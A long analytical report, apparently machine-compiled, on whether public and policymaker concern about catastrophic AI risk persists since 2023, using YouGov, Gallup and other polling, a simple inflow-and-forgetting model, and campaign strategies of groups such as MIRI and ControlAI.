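# Does public and policymaker awareness of catastrophic AI risk last?

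## What it means for awareness of a danger to last or decay

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence kills a very large number of people, ends humanity or permanently removes human control over the future. Most researchers who worry about it are thinking of systems well beyond today's, often called superintelligence. Such systems would outperform people at practically every mental task, and their makers might be unable to predict or correct their behaviour. These researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

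For decades only a small circle of academics, engineers and donors discussed catastrophic AI risk, but in 2023 the subject reached a wider audience. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has drawn 31,810 signatures. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress for the first time, appearing before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Two weeks later Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for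 AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In November the British government brought ministers and executives to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety.

### Why people pay for awareness

The extinction statement had a modest stated purpose. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that such concerns were difficult to voice and that the statement aimed to "open up discussion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to policy and communications after long focusing on technical research, wanted much more from public attention. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* sought a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, which governments would have to impose. MIRI argued that lawmakers had to understand the danger fully, because those who only half understood it would bargain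 the measure down to nothing, as they do with ordinary bills. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected lawmakers would act sooner if their voters were asking for a halt.

ControlAI, a campaign group founded in October 2023, makes a similar argument. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call basic awareness the primary bottleneck to an international ban on superintelligence (ASI). Their evidence is more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never heard anyone explain extinction risk. They estimate that their group would have about a 10% chance of winning a ban with a budget of $50 million a year and about a 30% chance with $500 million, but concede that these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. The post is also an appeal to donors, which is a reason to discount its claims somewhat.

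Spending on awareness of catastrophic AI risk has shifted towards the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes wealthy donors spending hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and a later turn to social video; one episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million views. All of this spending rests on the assumption that awareness will last until somebody needs it.

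### Awareness, concern, salience and legislative attention

In this report, awareness means knowing of the risk, worrying about it and attending to it, which is too loosely defined to measure. Concern, which pollsters can measure, is the share of people who say they are worried when asked about the risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's priorities. The best test of it is a question that names no issue, such as the old survey question about the most important problem facing the country. Legislative attention is the parliamentary hearings, bills, votes and speeches on an issue.

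Suppose a town has a dangerous crossing outside a school, and everybody knows about it. When a pollster asks residents whether they worry that a car will hit a child there, seven in ten say yes. When she asks the same people to name the town's biggest problem, without giving them a list, most talk about rents and buses, and perhaps one in a hundred mentions the crossing. The council hasn't discussed it in four years. Concern is therefore high, while salience is almost nil and legislative attention is nil. Then a lorry injures a pupil. Within days, a third of the town names the crossing unprompted, and the council meets twice and orders a traffic light. A year later, the light still works, though nobody brings up the crossing any more.

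*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien 2003) separates the importance of an issue (the weight people give it when they judge politicians) from the degree to which it is a problem (the distance between what they want and what they are getting). In his account, people answer the survey question with the issue for which the product of the two is largest. The parents in the town care about their children's safety as much as ever after the light goes up, but safety is now less of a problem. An issue can also drop out of the answers because a different one got worse. In Gallup polls, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy and of foreign affairs moved in opposite directions between 1945 and 1972 but not between 1973 and 2000, so one issue sometimes crowds out another, but not always.

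Low salience is therefore weak evidence of indifference. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, point out that few Americans name global warming or the environment as the country's most important problem, but that a differently worded question elicits more concern. Asking about a specific danger, however, can overstate concern. When YouGov polled Americans in April 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, but more of them worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity (66%) than about humanity ending at all (43%), which suggests that naming a cause produces some of the worry. Campaigners know that concern alone isn't enough. One of the hurdles Miotti and colleagues considered in reaching their 10% estimate is that extinction risk must become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries.

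Researchers measure legislative attention by counting how often a topic comes up. For a 1993 book, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced attention to nuclear power, pesticides and other topics through more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings, as Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman recount in *The Comparative Agendas Project*. The project itself now applies one coding scheme to debates, speeches, hearings and laws in many countries.

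### A model of inflow and forgetting

Let A be concern, in percentage points of the population, and t time in months. News, advocacy and events add to concern at a rate of s points a month. Meanwhile people forget, lose interest or decide that the alarm was false, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which this happens, as a fraction of current concern per month. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = s - \lambda A$$

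where the left-hand side is the speed at which concern is changing. The loss is proportional to A, so a very worried public sheds more points a month than a slightly worried one.

Concern stops changing when inflow and loss are equal, that is when s = λA. The level at which this happens is the floor:

$$F = \frac{s}{\lambda}$$

To find the path towards it, write D = A − F for the part of concern that lies above the floor. F is constant, so D changes exactly as fast as A does, and substituting gives dD/dt = s − λ(D + F) = −λD, because λF is just s. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size shrinks exponentially, so D after t months is its starting value times e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718. Adding the floor back gives

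$$A(t) = F + (A_0 - F)e^{-\lambda t}$$

with A₀ the concern at the start. The half-life is the time at which e^(−λt) equals one half, and that is ln 2/λ, or roughly 0.69/λ. It applies only to the fading part, the part above the floor.

As an invented example, if s is 2 points a month and λ is 0.1, the floor is 20% and the half-life is about seven months. Awareness that starts at 50% falls to 35% after seven months and 27.5% after fourteen. If campaigners double the inflow to 4 points a month, the floor rises to 40%, but the half-life is still seven months because it does not depend on s. If they then stop, awareness falls back toward 20% with the same half-life.

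A focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a danger, raises concern immediately. Suppose each event adds J points and one occurs every T months. Once the pattern has settled, gains and losses cancel over each cycle, so average concern is (s + J/T)/λ. If each event adds 12 points and one occurs every six months, on top of the original inflow of 2 points a month, concern averages 40% and swings between about 35% and 47%. A poll taken once a year, always at the same point in the cycle, would show no change.

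Real polls are hard to interpret mainly because a level series may mean either that people forget slowly or that they forget fast but hear about the subject constantly. Only a period with little news can distinguish the two, and AI has had few of those lately. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had drawn over 110 million views in September. A high poll reading from that month is evidence about s but very little evidence about λ.

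The equation comes from advertising. Marinelli (2005), in *The Stochastic Goodwill Problem*, traces it to Nerlove and Arrow, who treated a product's good name as a stock that spending builds up and time wears down. It is a crude description of public worry. First, a single decay rate λ is probably wrong. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) splits the decline in Wikipedia page views into two phases, and *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) fits mentions of the recently dead with a burst that fades quickly at first and ever more slowly later, on top of a constant baseline. If worry behaves likewise, forecasts for the following years based on the first weeks after an event will be too pessimistic. Page views and mentions measure attention, however, which may fade faster than worry. Second, the inflow isn't simply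 proportional to effort. Miotti and colleagues expect that an average person must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. If so, a small campaign might have almost no effect. Third, the equation suits concern much better than salience, which can collapse when a war or a recession begins even though nobody has forgotten the danger.

### Three hypotheses about concern since 2023

If concern has lasted, the data series that began in 2023 stay level or rise, even in months without much news. If it has decayed, they fall towards a floor between events, quickly at first and then more slowly, and each new event raises them for a while. Even after decay, that floor may well be above the 2022 level.

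The remaining possibility is that concern has been redirected, meaning that total worry about AI holds steady while the catastrophic share of it shrinks, because people who once spoke of extinction now speak of jobs, children or data centres. To detect this, we need the total as well as the share, because the share also falls when worry about other harms grows. Suppose 60% of people worry about AI and 30% worry about catastrophe in particular. If the figures later become 60% and 15%, the worry has moved, and it is reasonable to suspect displacement (worry about one harm pushing out worry about another). If they become 90% and 30%, the catastrophic share has fallen from a half to a third, even though no one need have stopped worrying about catastrophe.

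Some of the shift in attention from extinction to other AI issues is deliberate. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announces spending of up to $8 million by the organisation behind the pause letter. It argues for regulation by citing jobs, children and family life, and does not mention extinction. ControlAI, by contrast, considers it a failure if its staff push topics such as job loss. Listeners can also shift the subject. Miotti and colleagues recount that Altman once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that when a US senator later asked whether he had meant jobs, Altman talked about employment without correcting him. These cases show what people are being told, but polls are needed to find out what the public then worries about.

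### Why the level of awareness and its worth can differ

Even a full record of A would not show whether the awareness was worth building. In the town with the crossing, worry matters most in the week when the council sets its budget and an engineer has a drawing of the traffic light ready. A month after the budget vote, the same worry achieves less. Without a drawing, it may lead only to a warning sign. Likewise, concern about AI is worth more when a government is deciding on a law or treaty, and less if no workable policy is ready or the decision has already been made, for instance because the dangerous system exists. It may even do harm. Miotti and colleagues think that vague dislike of AI sometimes does, because it encourages half-measures that do not address superintelligence.

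In Marinelli's paper, a firm cares only about how well known its product is on launch day. Goodwill bought months earlier will have partly worn off by then, so early spending is poor value. When costs and rewards are both linear, the best plan is to spend nothing until a certain date and then spend at the maximum rate until launch, even if goodwill is subject to random shocks. The start date depends on how fast goodwill fades and on what it is worth. Leaving interest rates aside, if a point of goodwill on launch day is worth four times what it costs to buy, the firm should begin two half-lives before launch, which is fourteen months with the invented half-life of seven months.

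This would be an argument against most of the awareness work done since 2023 if campaigners, like the firm, knew the date they were preparing for. But nobody knows when governments will make the decisions that matter about AI, or whether they will make them all at one time, so a campaign that waits may start too late. Early work may also produce things that fade slowly or not at all. ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a public statement, on the theory that each signature makes the next easier to get. MIRI prioritizes what it calls "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, over "wave" content that lasts for a news cycle.

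The most lasting result of awareness would be institutionalisation, which turns attention into laws, offices, budgets or duties that continue when attention drops. For example, MIRI wants governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls that a halt would require, so that a later government could order one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued similarly in 2023 that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. If campaigners get such institutions while people are paying attention, a later fall in concern sets them back much less.

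## How many people have worried about AI catastrophe since 2023

In YouGov polls, the share of Americans concerned "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by December 2024, and was back at 45% by April 2026. YouGov asked practically the same question each time.

Series like this are rare. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys about AI are snapshots, which makes changes in opinion hard to track. YouGov's question covers only extinction, which is somewhat narrower than catastrophic AI risk. Someone who fears that AI will permanently take control from people but leave them alive might answer "not concerned".

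### The YouGov readings

The first poll, YouGov (2023), surveyed 20,810 adults twelve days after the pause letter came out. A second poll followed within days, and YouGov repeated the question that November. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* is a second-hand source for the December 2024 figure. YouGov (2025) covers March and June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) covers spring 2026.

| Interviews | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Margin of error (points) |
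| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% | ±0.9* |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 46% | about ±3 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% | ±2.8* |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% | ±3.8* |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 43% | about ±4 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 45% | ±3.8 |

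A margin of ±3.8 points means that in about 19 polls out of 20, chance in who answered would move the result by no more than 3.8 points. A random sample of 1,099 people would have a margin of 3.0 points. YouGov reports 3.8 because it counts some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the country, which reduces precision. The starred margins are estimates that assume the same loss of precision. All of the margins are probably too small, since YouGov recruits from people who signed up to take surveys, and no formula captures how they differ from everybody else.

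The margin of error on the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 is far too large to be chance, because the margin on that difference is 3.9 points. The dip from April to November 2023 was 3 points against a margin of 2.9, so rounding alone could determine whether it exceeds the margin. However, the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23% over the same months, well beyond sampling error. So concern had probably begun to fade by November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit.

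The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is barely larger than the margin of error, and only if the March poll had about as many respondents as the polls before and after it. The seven-point rise from December 2024 to June 2025 exceeds its margin of about 5.5 points more clearly. The further two-point rise by April 2026 could easily be sampling error, as could the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026. The March 2025 result was within a point of the December 2024 low, which suggests that the low was not a fluke.

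The switch from polling all adults to polling only adult citizens matters little. YouGov polled each group once in April 2023 and got 46% both times. Noncitizens are under a tenth of American adults, so even if they differed from citizens by 20 points, leaving them out would change the total by two points at most.

The share who are very concerned has been steadier than the total, at 16% to 19% in every wave where the table includes it. The share giving no view rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in April 2026. Among those who gave a view, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% that November and 54% in April 2026. On this measure, the recovery looks complete and the dip in late 2023 looks more serious than in the headline figures.

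In a later YouGov poll, 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives barely changed (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). If liberals are about a quarter of the public and concern among everybody else hasn't changed, the national figure would be about five points higher than in 2023, or close to 50%. This is a rough inference, because concern among moderates may have changed too.

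### How fast concern faded

The fall from 46% to 36% took 20 months. In the model of inflow and forgetting, the half-life follows from the starting level A₀, the level Aₜ after t months and the floor F:

$$\text{half-life} = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln\left(\dfrac{A_0 - F}{A_t - F}\right)}$$

With a floor of zero, the fraction is 46/36 and its logarithm is 0.245. Dividing 20 × ln 2, which is 13.9, by that logarithm gives a half-life of about 57 months. With a floor of 30%, the part of concern that can fade shrinks from 16 points to 6, the logarithm is 0.981, and the half-life of that part is about 14 months. The same two polls are therefore compatible with either half-life.

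The answer depends on the assumed floor. The inflow in the table below is the amount that news and advocacy must have added each month to maintain that floor.

| Assumed floor | Half-life | Implied inflow (points a month) | Predicted concern in November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 57 months | 0 | 42.0% |
| 20% | 29 months | 0.5 | 41.7% |
| 30% | 14 months | 1.5 | 41.1% |
| 35% | 6 months | 4.2 | 39.5% |

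The November 2023 poll doesn't help much in choosing between these predictions, because the first three lie within a point of one another and the poll's margin of error is 2.8 points. Only the floor of 35% looks even slightly doubtful.

No exponential decay curve passes through all three readings, even though the curve has only three unknowns (the start, the floor and the forgetting rate). Concern fell by about 0.4 points a month up to November 2023 and by nearly 0.6 points a month afterwards, whereas exponential decay always slows down. To fit the curve, we have to attribute some of the pattern to sampling error, and many different floors then fit. The estimated half-life also depends heavily on the December 2024 reading, which is itself uncertain. With a floor of 30%, the half-life is about 30 months if true concern that month was 40%, and about seven months if true concern was 32%.

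The readings of 36% and 37% don't establish that concern has reached a floor. Even with the slowest decay in the table, concern would have dropped by less than two points between those two polls, far too little for polls of this size to detect. Establishing a floor would take several readings during a long quiet period, preferably with larger samples.

A floor of zero is one of the less believable possibilities, because it means that nothing fed concern between April 2023 and December 2024, a period that included the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Something must have fed it, so 57 months is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate, at least if we take the 46% and the 36% at face value.

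The 2025 rebound is more informative. If inflow and forgetting are constant, concern above its floor can only fall, so something must have changed for it to climb from 36% to 43% in seven months. In the version with a 30% floor, inflow would have had to double from about 1.5 to about 3 points a month, then continue at about 2.4 to produce 45% in April 2026. Slower forgetting could also explain the rise, but the rate would have had to drop by about three quarters, and it is hard to see why it would. Higher inflow is much more likely. The 2023 and 2026 readings are therefore similar, but that is poor evidence that worry from 2023 survived. More likely, part of it faded and new worry replaced it.

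The polls offer little support for the idea that concern faded because people got used to AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. At the low point in December 2024, Nanji reports, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Neither comparison follows the same people over time, and age may explain the differences, since young adults worry more about extinction than older adults do and may use AI more. But if familiarity were the main reason concern faded, one would expect people who use AI often or know a lot about it to be less concerned than others.

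### Polls about AI in general

Other organisations have repeated questions for longer, or with bigger samples, but they ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, up from 50% a year earlier. With 3,488 adults surveyed in 2026 and a margin of error of 1.8 points, that change is about the size expected from sampling error alone. Pew also found that excitement has fallen in every age group since 2021.

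Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) shows a much larger change. The group, which campaigns for health research, asks people to choose between two statements, one about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks to their quality of life. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49% by January 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%. The speed of the change is unclear because the group dates its first wave to 2020 in its charts but to August 2023 in a source note. The risks the group lists are job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data, so the rise may not reflect fear of extinction.

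Gallup (2026), in its yearly survey with Bentley University, found another trend, with attitudes to AI improving for two years and then cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry after a week of public warnings about the technology. This worry is also about AI's impact in general. The survey series on extinction is American, so concern about extinction may have followed a different path elsewhere.

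In the spring of 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. At about the same time, YouGov found that 45% were concerned about AI ending humanity. Quoting the 80% as evidence of fear of catastrophe therefore overstates that fear by a wide margin.

YouGov's surveys allow a closer comparison because they include questions about both AI's general effects on society and extinction. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% that June, and was 46% in April 2026. Concern about extinction also rose and then levelled off over this period, but by March 2025 it had gained only one point, compared with six for the general measure. Part of the 2025 rebound may have come from people who had soured on AI for other reasons and then answered every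 question about it more pessimistically. Two series with a handful of readings can't establish this, but the possibility is a reason not to credit the whole rebound to warnings about extinction.

### How wording changes the answer

Readers of the first YouGov poll objected that it had led people towards worry. Before the question about extinction, respondents were asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause, and the pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran the second poll a few days later and removed both influences. It asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. The one in ten who called extinction by AI impossible were not asked how concerned they were. The result was again 46%.

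This is good evidence that the 2023 figure did not depend on those two questions, but weaker evidence that earlier questions did not affect the later waves. In April 2026 the question on extinction came thirtieth in YouGov's published list, after questions about deepfakes, job losses, conscious machines and the use of deadly force. Those earlier questions could make people more worried or make extinction seem far-fetched by comparison, and YouGov has not published a test of their effect.

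Changing the verb in a poll question can change the result by more than any movement in the series. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed (Meyer, 2023, *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*). The 61% is 15 points above YouGov's April figure. However, people can agree that a threat is possible without being worried about it, and a threat to humanity may fall well short of the end of humanity.

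The same caution applies to recent headlines. In September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity in a poll reported by The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Next to YouGov's 45% from April, either number would suggest a large jump, but the questions differ, so some of the gap would exist even if opinion had not changed.

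Pollsters also sample different populations. YouGov now samples adult citizens, whereas the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters and gives less weight to people who fail attention checks. Likely voters are older than the public as a whole, and concern about AI varies with age. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those 65 and over.

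Some changes of wording make little difference. In February 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. That is four points below the figure for AI a month later, a gap within sampling error. Since AI is a technology, the figure for any technology should have been at least as high as the figure for AI. Many people seem either to think of AI when they hear the broader question or to have a general sense of dread that they report whenever asked.

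In the April 2023 retest, YouGov also ran an experiment on support for a six-month pause, randomly splitting its sample into three groups. Support was 57% among people shown no arguments, 61% among those told of technology leaders' fears, and 60% among those also shown critics' replies. With only about 330 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The wording that got 61% had got 69% in the first poll, shortly after the pause letter, so the timing or the preceding questions may have mattered more than the arguments.

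### Being concerned and thinking it likely

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023. Because a person who is "concerned" about extinction from AI may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that she feels anxious about it, the organisation asked about probability and worry separately (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty.

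YouGov's 46% from the same month is compatible with these figures, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be concerned about it. The time limit in the question also affects the answers. When YouGov asked, without setting a date, how likely AI was to end humanity, 44% called it very or somewhat likely, twice the share that Rethink Priorities found when it asked about extinction within fifty years. Some of YouGov's respondents were presumably thinking of centuries.

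The gap between how likely people think a danger is and how much it concerns them varies from one danger to another. In the YouGov retest, 62% considered an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. For AI, the two figures were nearly equal.

Far fewer people worry about AI in their daily lives than say they are concerned about it. When Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, 72% said little or not at all, and fewer than one in ten said a lot. The question covered every harm from AI, so daily worry about extinction must be rarer still. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry than people who expected extinction, possibly because losing a job is easier to picture.

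Respondents might have hidden their fears to avoid seeming irrational. To check, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. A few respondents may have hidden their fears, but the gap could just as well be due to bad guessing.

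Few pollsters have repeated the question of how likely people think extinction from AI is, so nobody can calculate how quickly belief in the risk fades, as opposed to concern about it. In a 2026 poll by The Argument, an online magazine, roughly a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. That is close to the 2023 figure for extinction within fifty years, but the two polls differ too much in population and wording to tell whether opinion changed.

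### AI among the causes of extinction

In the YouGov retest, AI ranked fifth of nine dangers by the share of people concerned. Among Americans, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war, 53% about pandemics, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. Fewer were concerned about an act of God or an asteroid (37%). These results partly reflect a general readiness to worry, since one respondent in ten was concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion.

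Fewer people pick AI when they can choose only one threat. When Rethink Priorities asked respondents for the most likely cause of extinction, 4% picked AI, 42% nuclear war and 8% a pandemic. Climate change and asteroids also ranked above AI.

Over two years later, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered 1,128 adult citizens a longer list and let them choose up to three causes. In August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% robots or AI. The 16% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4%, because respondents in 2025 named about two causes each on average, which gave AI more chances to be chosen. AI made up about 8% of all the choices. Concern about AI may have risen somewhat, but AI still ranked behind the same four dangers.

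YouGov's June 2025 poll, seven weeks earlier, found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Even if everyone who named AI in August shared that concern, more than 60% of concerned Americans did not name it among the three most likely causes of extinction.

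## How AI ranks among voters' priorities

In April 2026, YouGov found that 45% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and only 1% gave an answer related to computers or technology.

### Why a worried voter may vote on something else

Nobody has to be confused to hold both views. In an election, a voter chooses between candidates rather than between dangers. In a simple model of issue voting, she gives each issue i a weight wᵢ for how much it matters to her, and judges how much better candidate 1 would handle it than candidate 2. Call that difference dᵢ, which is negative if candidate 2 would do better. She votes for candidate 1 if

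$$\sum_i w_i d_i > 0$$

Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 10 and rents a weight of 3. If she thinks both candidates would be equally useless on AI, the difference between them on that issue is 0. AI then contributes 10 × 0 = 0 to her choice, and rents decide her vote.

Many Americans may see little or no difference between the parties on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. On economic policy, 37% agreed with the Democrats and 36% with the Republicans, leaving at most 27% who agreed with neither. A voter can disagree with both parties and still think one is worse, so the 51% is only a rough guide to how many see no difference.

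Voters may also give AI risk little weight. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, more than twice as many people thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years as within ten. Someone who expects the danger in the 2060s can reasonably worry more about this year's rent, especially if she doubts that Congress could do anything about AI.

### What people name without a list

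Pollsters who want to measure priority prefer open-ended questions because listing issues reminds people of them. Someone who hasn't thought about AI for months may pick it from a list, but she won't have that reminder when she decides whom to vote for.

Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" For its July poll, Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone. They could name several problems, so the percentages add up to 133%. Gallup sorts the answers into categories, and the closest one to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology".

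According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, this category drew 1% in August and September 2026 and less than 0.5% from May to July. From November 2025 to April 2026, it drew 1% in December and April and less than 0.5% in the other four months (Gallup, 2026).

In a sample of 1,200, 1% is about 12 people and 0.5% is six. Gallup's margin of error of ±4 points applies to shares near 50%. For a share near 1%, the margin is roughly ±0.8 points, so a single month's figure is uninformative. Two months in a row at 1% might reflect a real increase, but because Gallup rounds its figures, the increase could be from 0.4% to 0.6% or from almost nothing to 1.4%.

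In September 2026, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. Crime, abortion and the environment (including climate change) each got 1%, and guns got less than 0.5%. Candidates have fought elections over all of these issues, so an issue can matter politically even when only 1% of people think of it first.

The technology category is a poor match for AI. It may include complaints about phones or social media, while some concerns about AI may be counted elsewhere. Gallup may put someone who says AI will take their job under unemployment, which got 1% in September, and someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill under the cost of living. Its technology figure could therefore understate the priority of AI as a whole by a fair amount. Fear of extinction fits fewer categories. Gallup would presumably put it under technology or among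 the other non-economic problems, a leftover category that got 5% in September.

The question's wording can also hide concern about catastrophic risk. A person who expects a catastrophe in fifteen years could truthfully answer "inflation" when asked about a problem facing the country today.

### What a list adds

In June 2026, the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters to choose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. The table below compares the results, published in *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), with Gallup's for the same month.

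| Issue | Gallup, no list | Echelon Insights, first or second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of living | 14% | 46% |
| Immigration | 9% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 3% | 13% |
| Crime | 2% | 9% |
| Environment and climate change | 1% | 6% |
| AI (Gallup: computers and technology) | under 0.5% | 4% |
| Abortion | 1% | 2% |

AI gained proportionally more than any other issue in the table, which suggests that some voters care about it once reminded. But part of the gain arose because Echelon's respondents gave two answers each, while Gallup's gave about 1.4 on average. Three of AI's four points came from second choices.

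When people can choose only one issue, few choose AI, even when it is on the list. In the Echelon poll, it was the first choice of 1%. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) found the same share in May among 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts, who chose a top priority for Congress. In that poll, 2% chose the conflict with Iran and 1% chose housing.

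AI may be rising from this very low level. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January 2026 but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

### Expecting extinction and ranking AI low

YouGov and Gallup interviewed different people, so their figures can't show whether the same individuals expect a catastrophe and put other issues first. The Argument asked about both in a single poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

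By subtraction, about 2% of voters did both. So about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Allowing for rounding, the first figure could be from 4% to 11% and the second from 3% to 7%. Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were thus probably not much more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Most voters who ranked AI highly probably had other reasons, such as jobs.

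Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think that a danger stays theoretical to people until they see it affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion, was unpopular beforehand, but he thinks polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

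Both examples involve harms that people live through and can then vote about. Extinction would leave no voters, so a smaller disaster would have to make the danger feel real. Yank-Jacobs himself worries that it would take a crisis to make the issue a higher priority for voters.

Another possible explanation is that respondents don't mean what they tell pollsters about extinction, since answering "likely" in a survey commits them to nothing. The calculation above favours this view, because if the 27% were sincere, more than a small fraction of them would probably act on the belief when ranking issues. Rethink Priorities' finding that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life also supports it. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor-in-chief of The Argument, raised a similar doubt about the poll's finding that voters supported a universal basic income if AI caused widespread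 problems. She noted that support might depend on whether it paid $15,000 or $50,000, and that people hadn't thought the policy through.

However, the same gap between belief and priority exists for dangers that people surely fear. In YouGov's April 2023 retest, 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, taken during a war in the Middle East, 7% named that war, 2% named war in general or the fear of it, and 1% named national security. Few would conclude from this that Americans' fear of nuclear war is insincere. A large gap seems normal for dangers that are enormous, have not happened and are beyond any one voter's control.

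Many of the 27% would probably stand by their answer if pressed, but have never drawn any conclusion from it. A pollster could test this by asking what they would give up to prevent the danger, such as cheaper goods or faster growth, and by interviewing them again after a serious AI accident. If they ranked AI higher after the accident and other voters did not, their earlier belief was real but had not yet affected their priorities, as Jain and Yank-Jacobs suppose.

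### AI in the 2026 midterms

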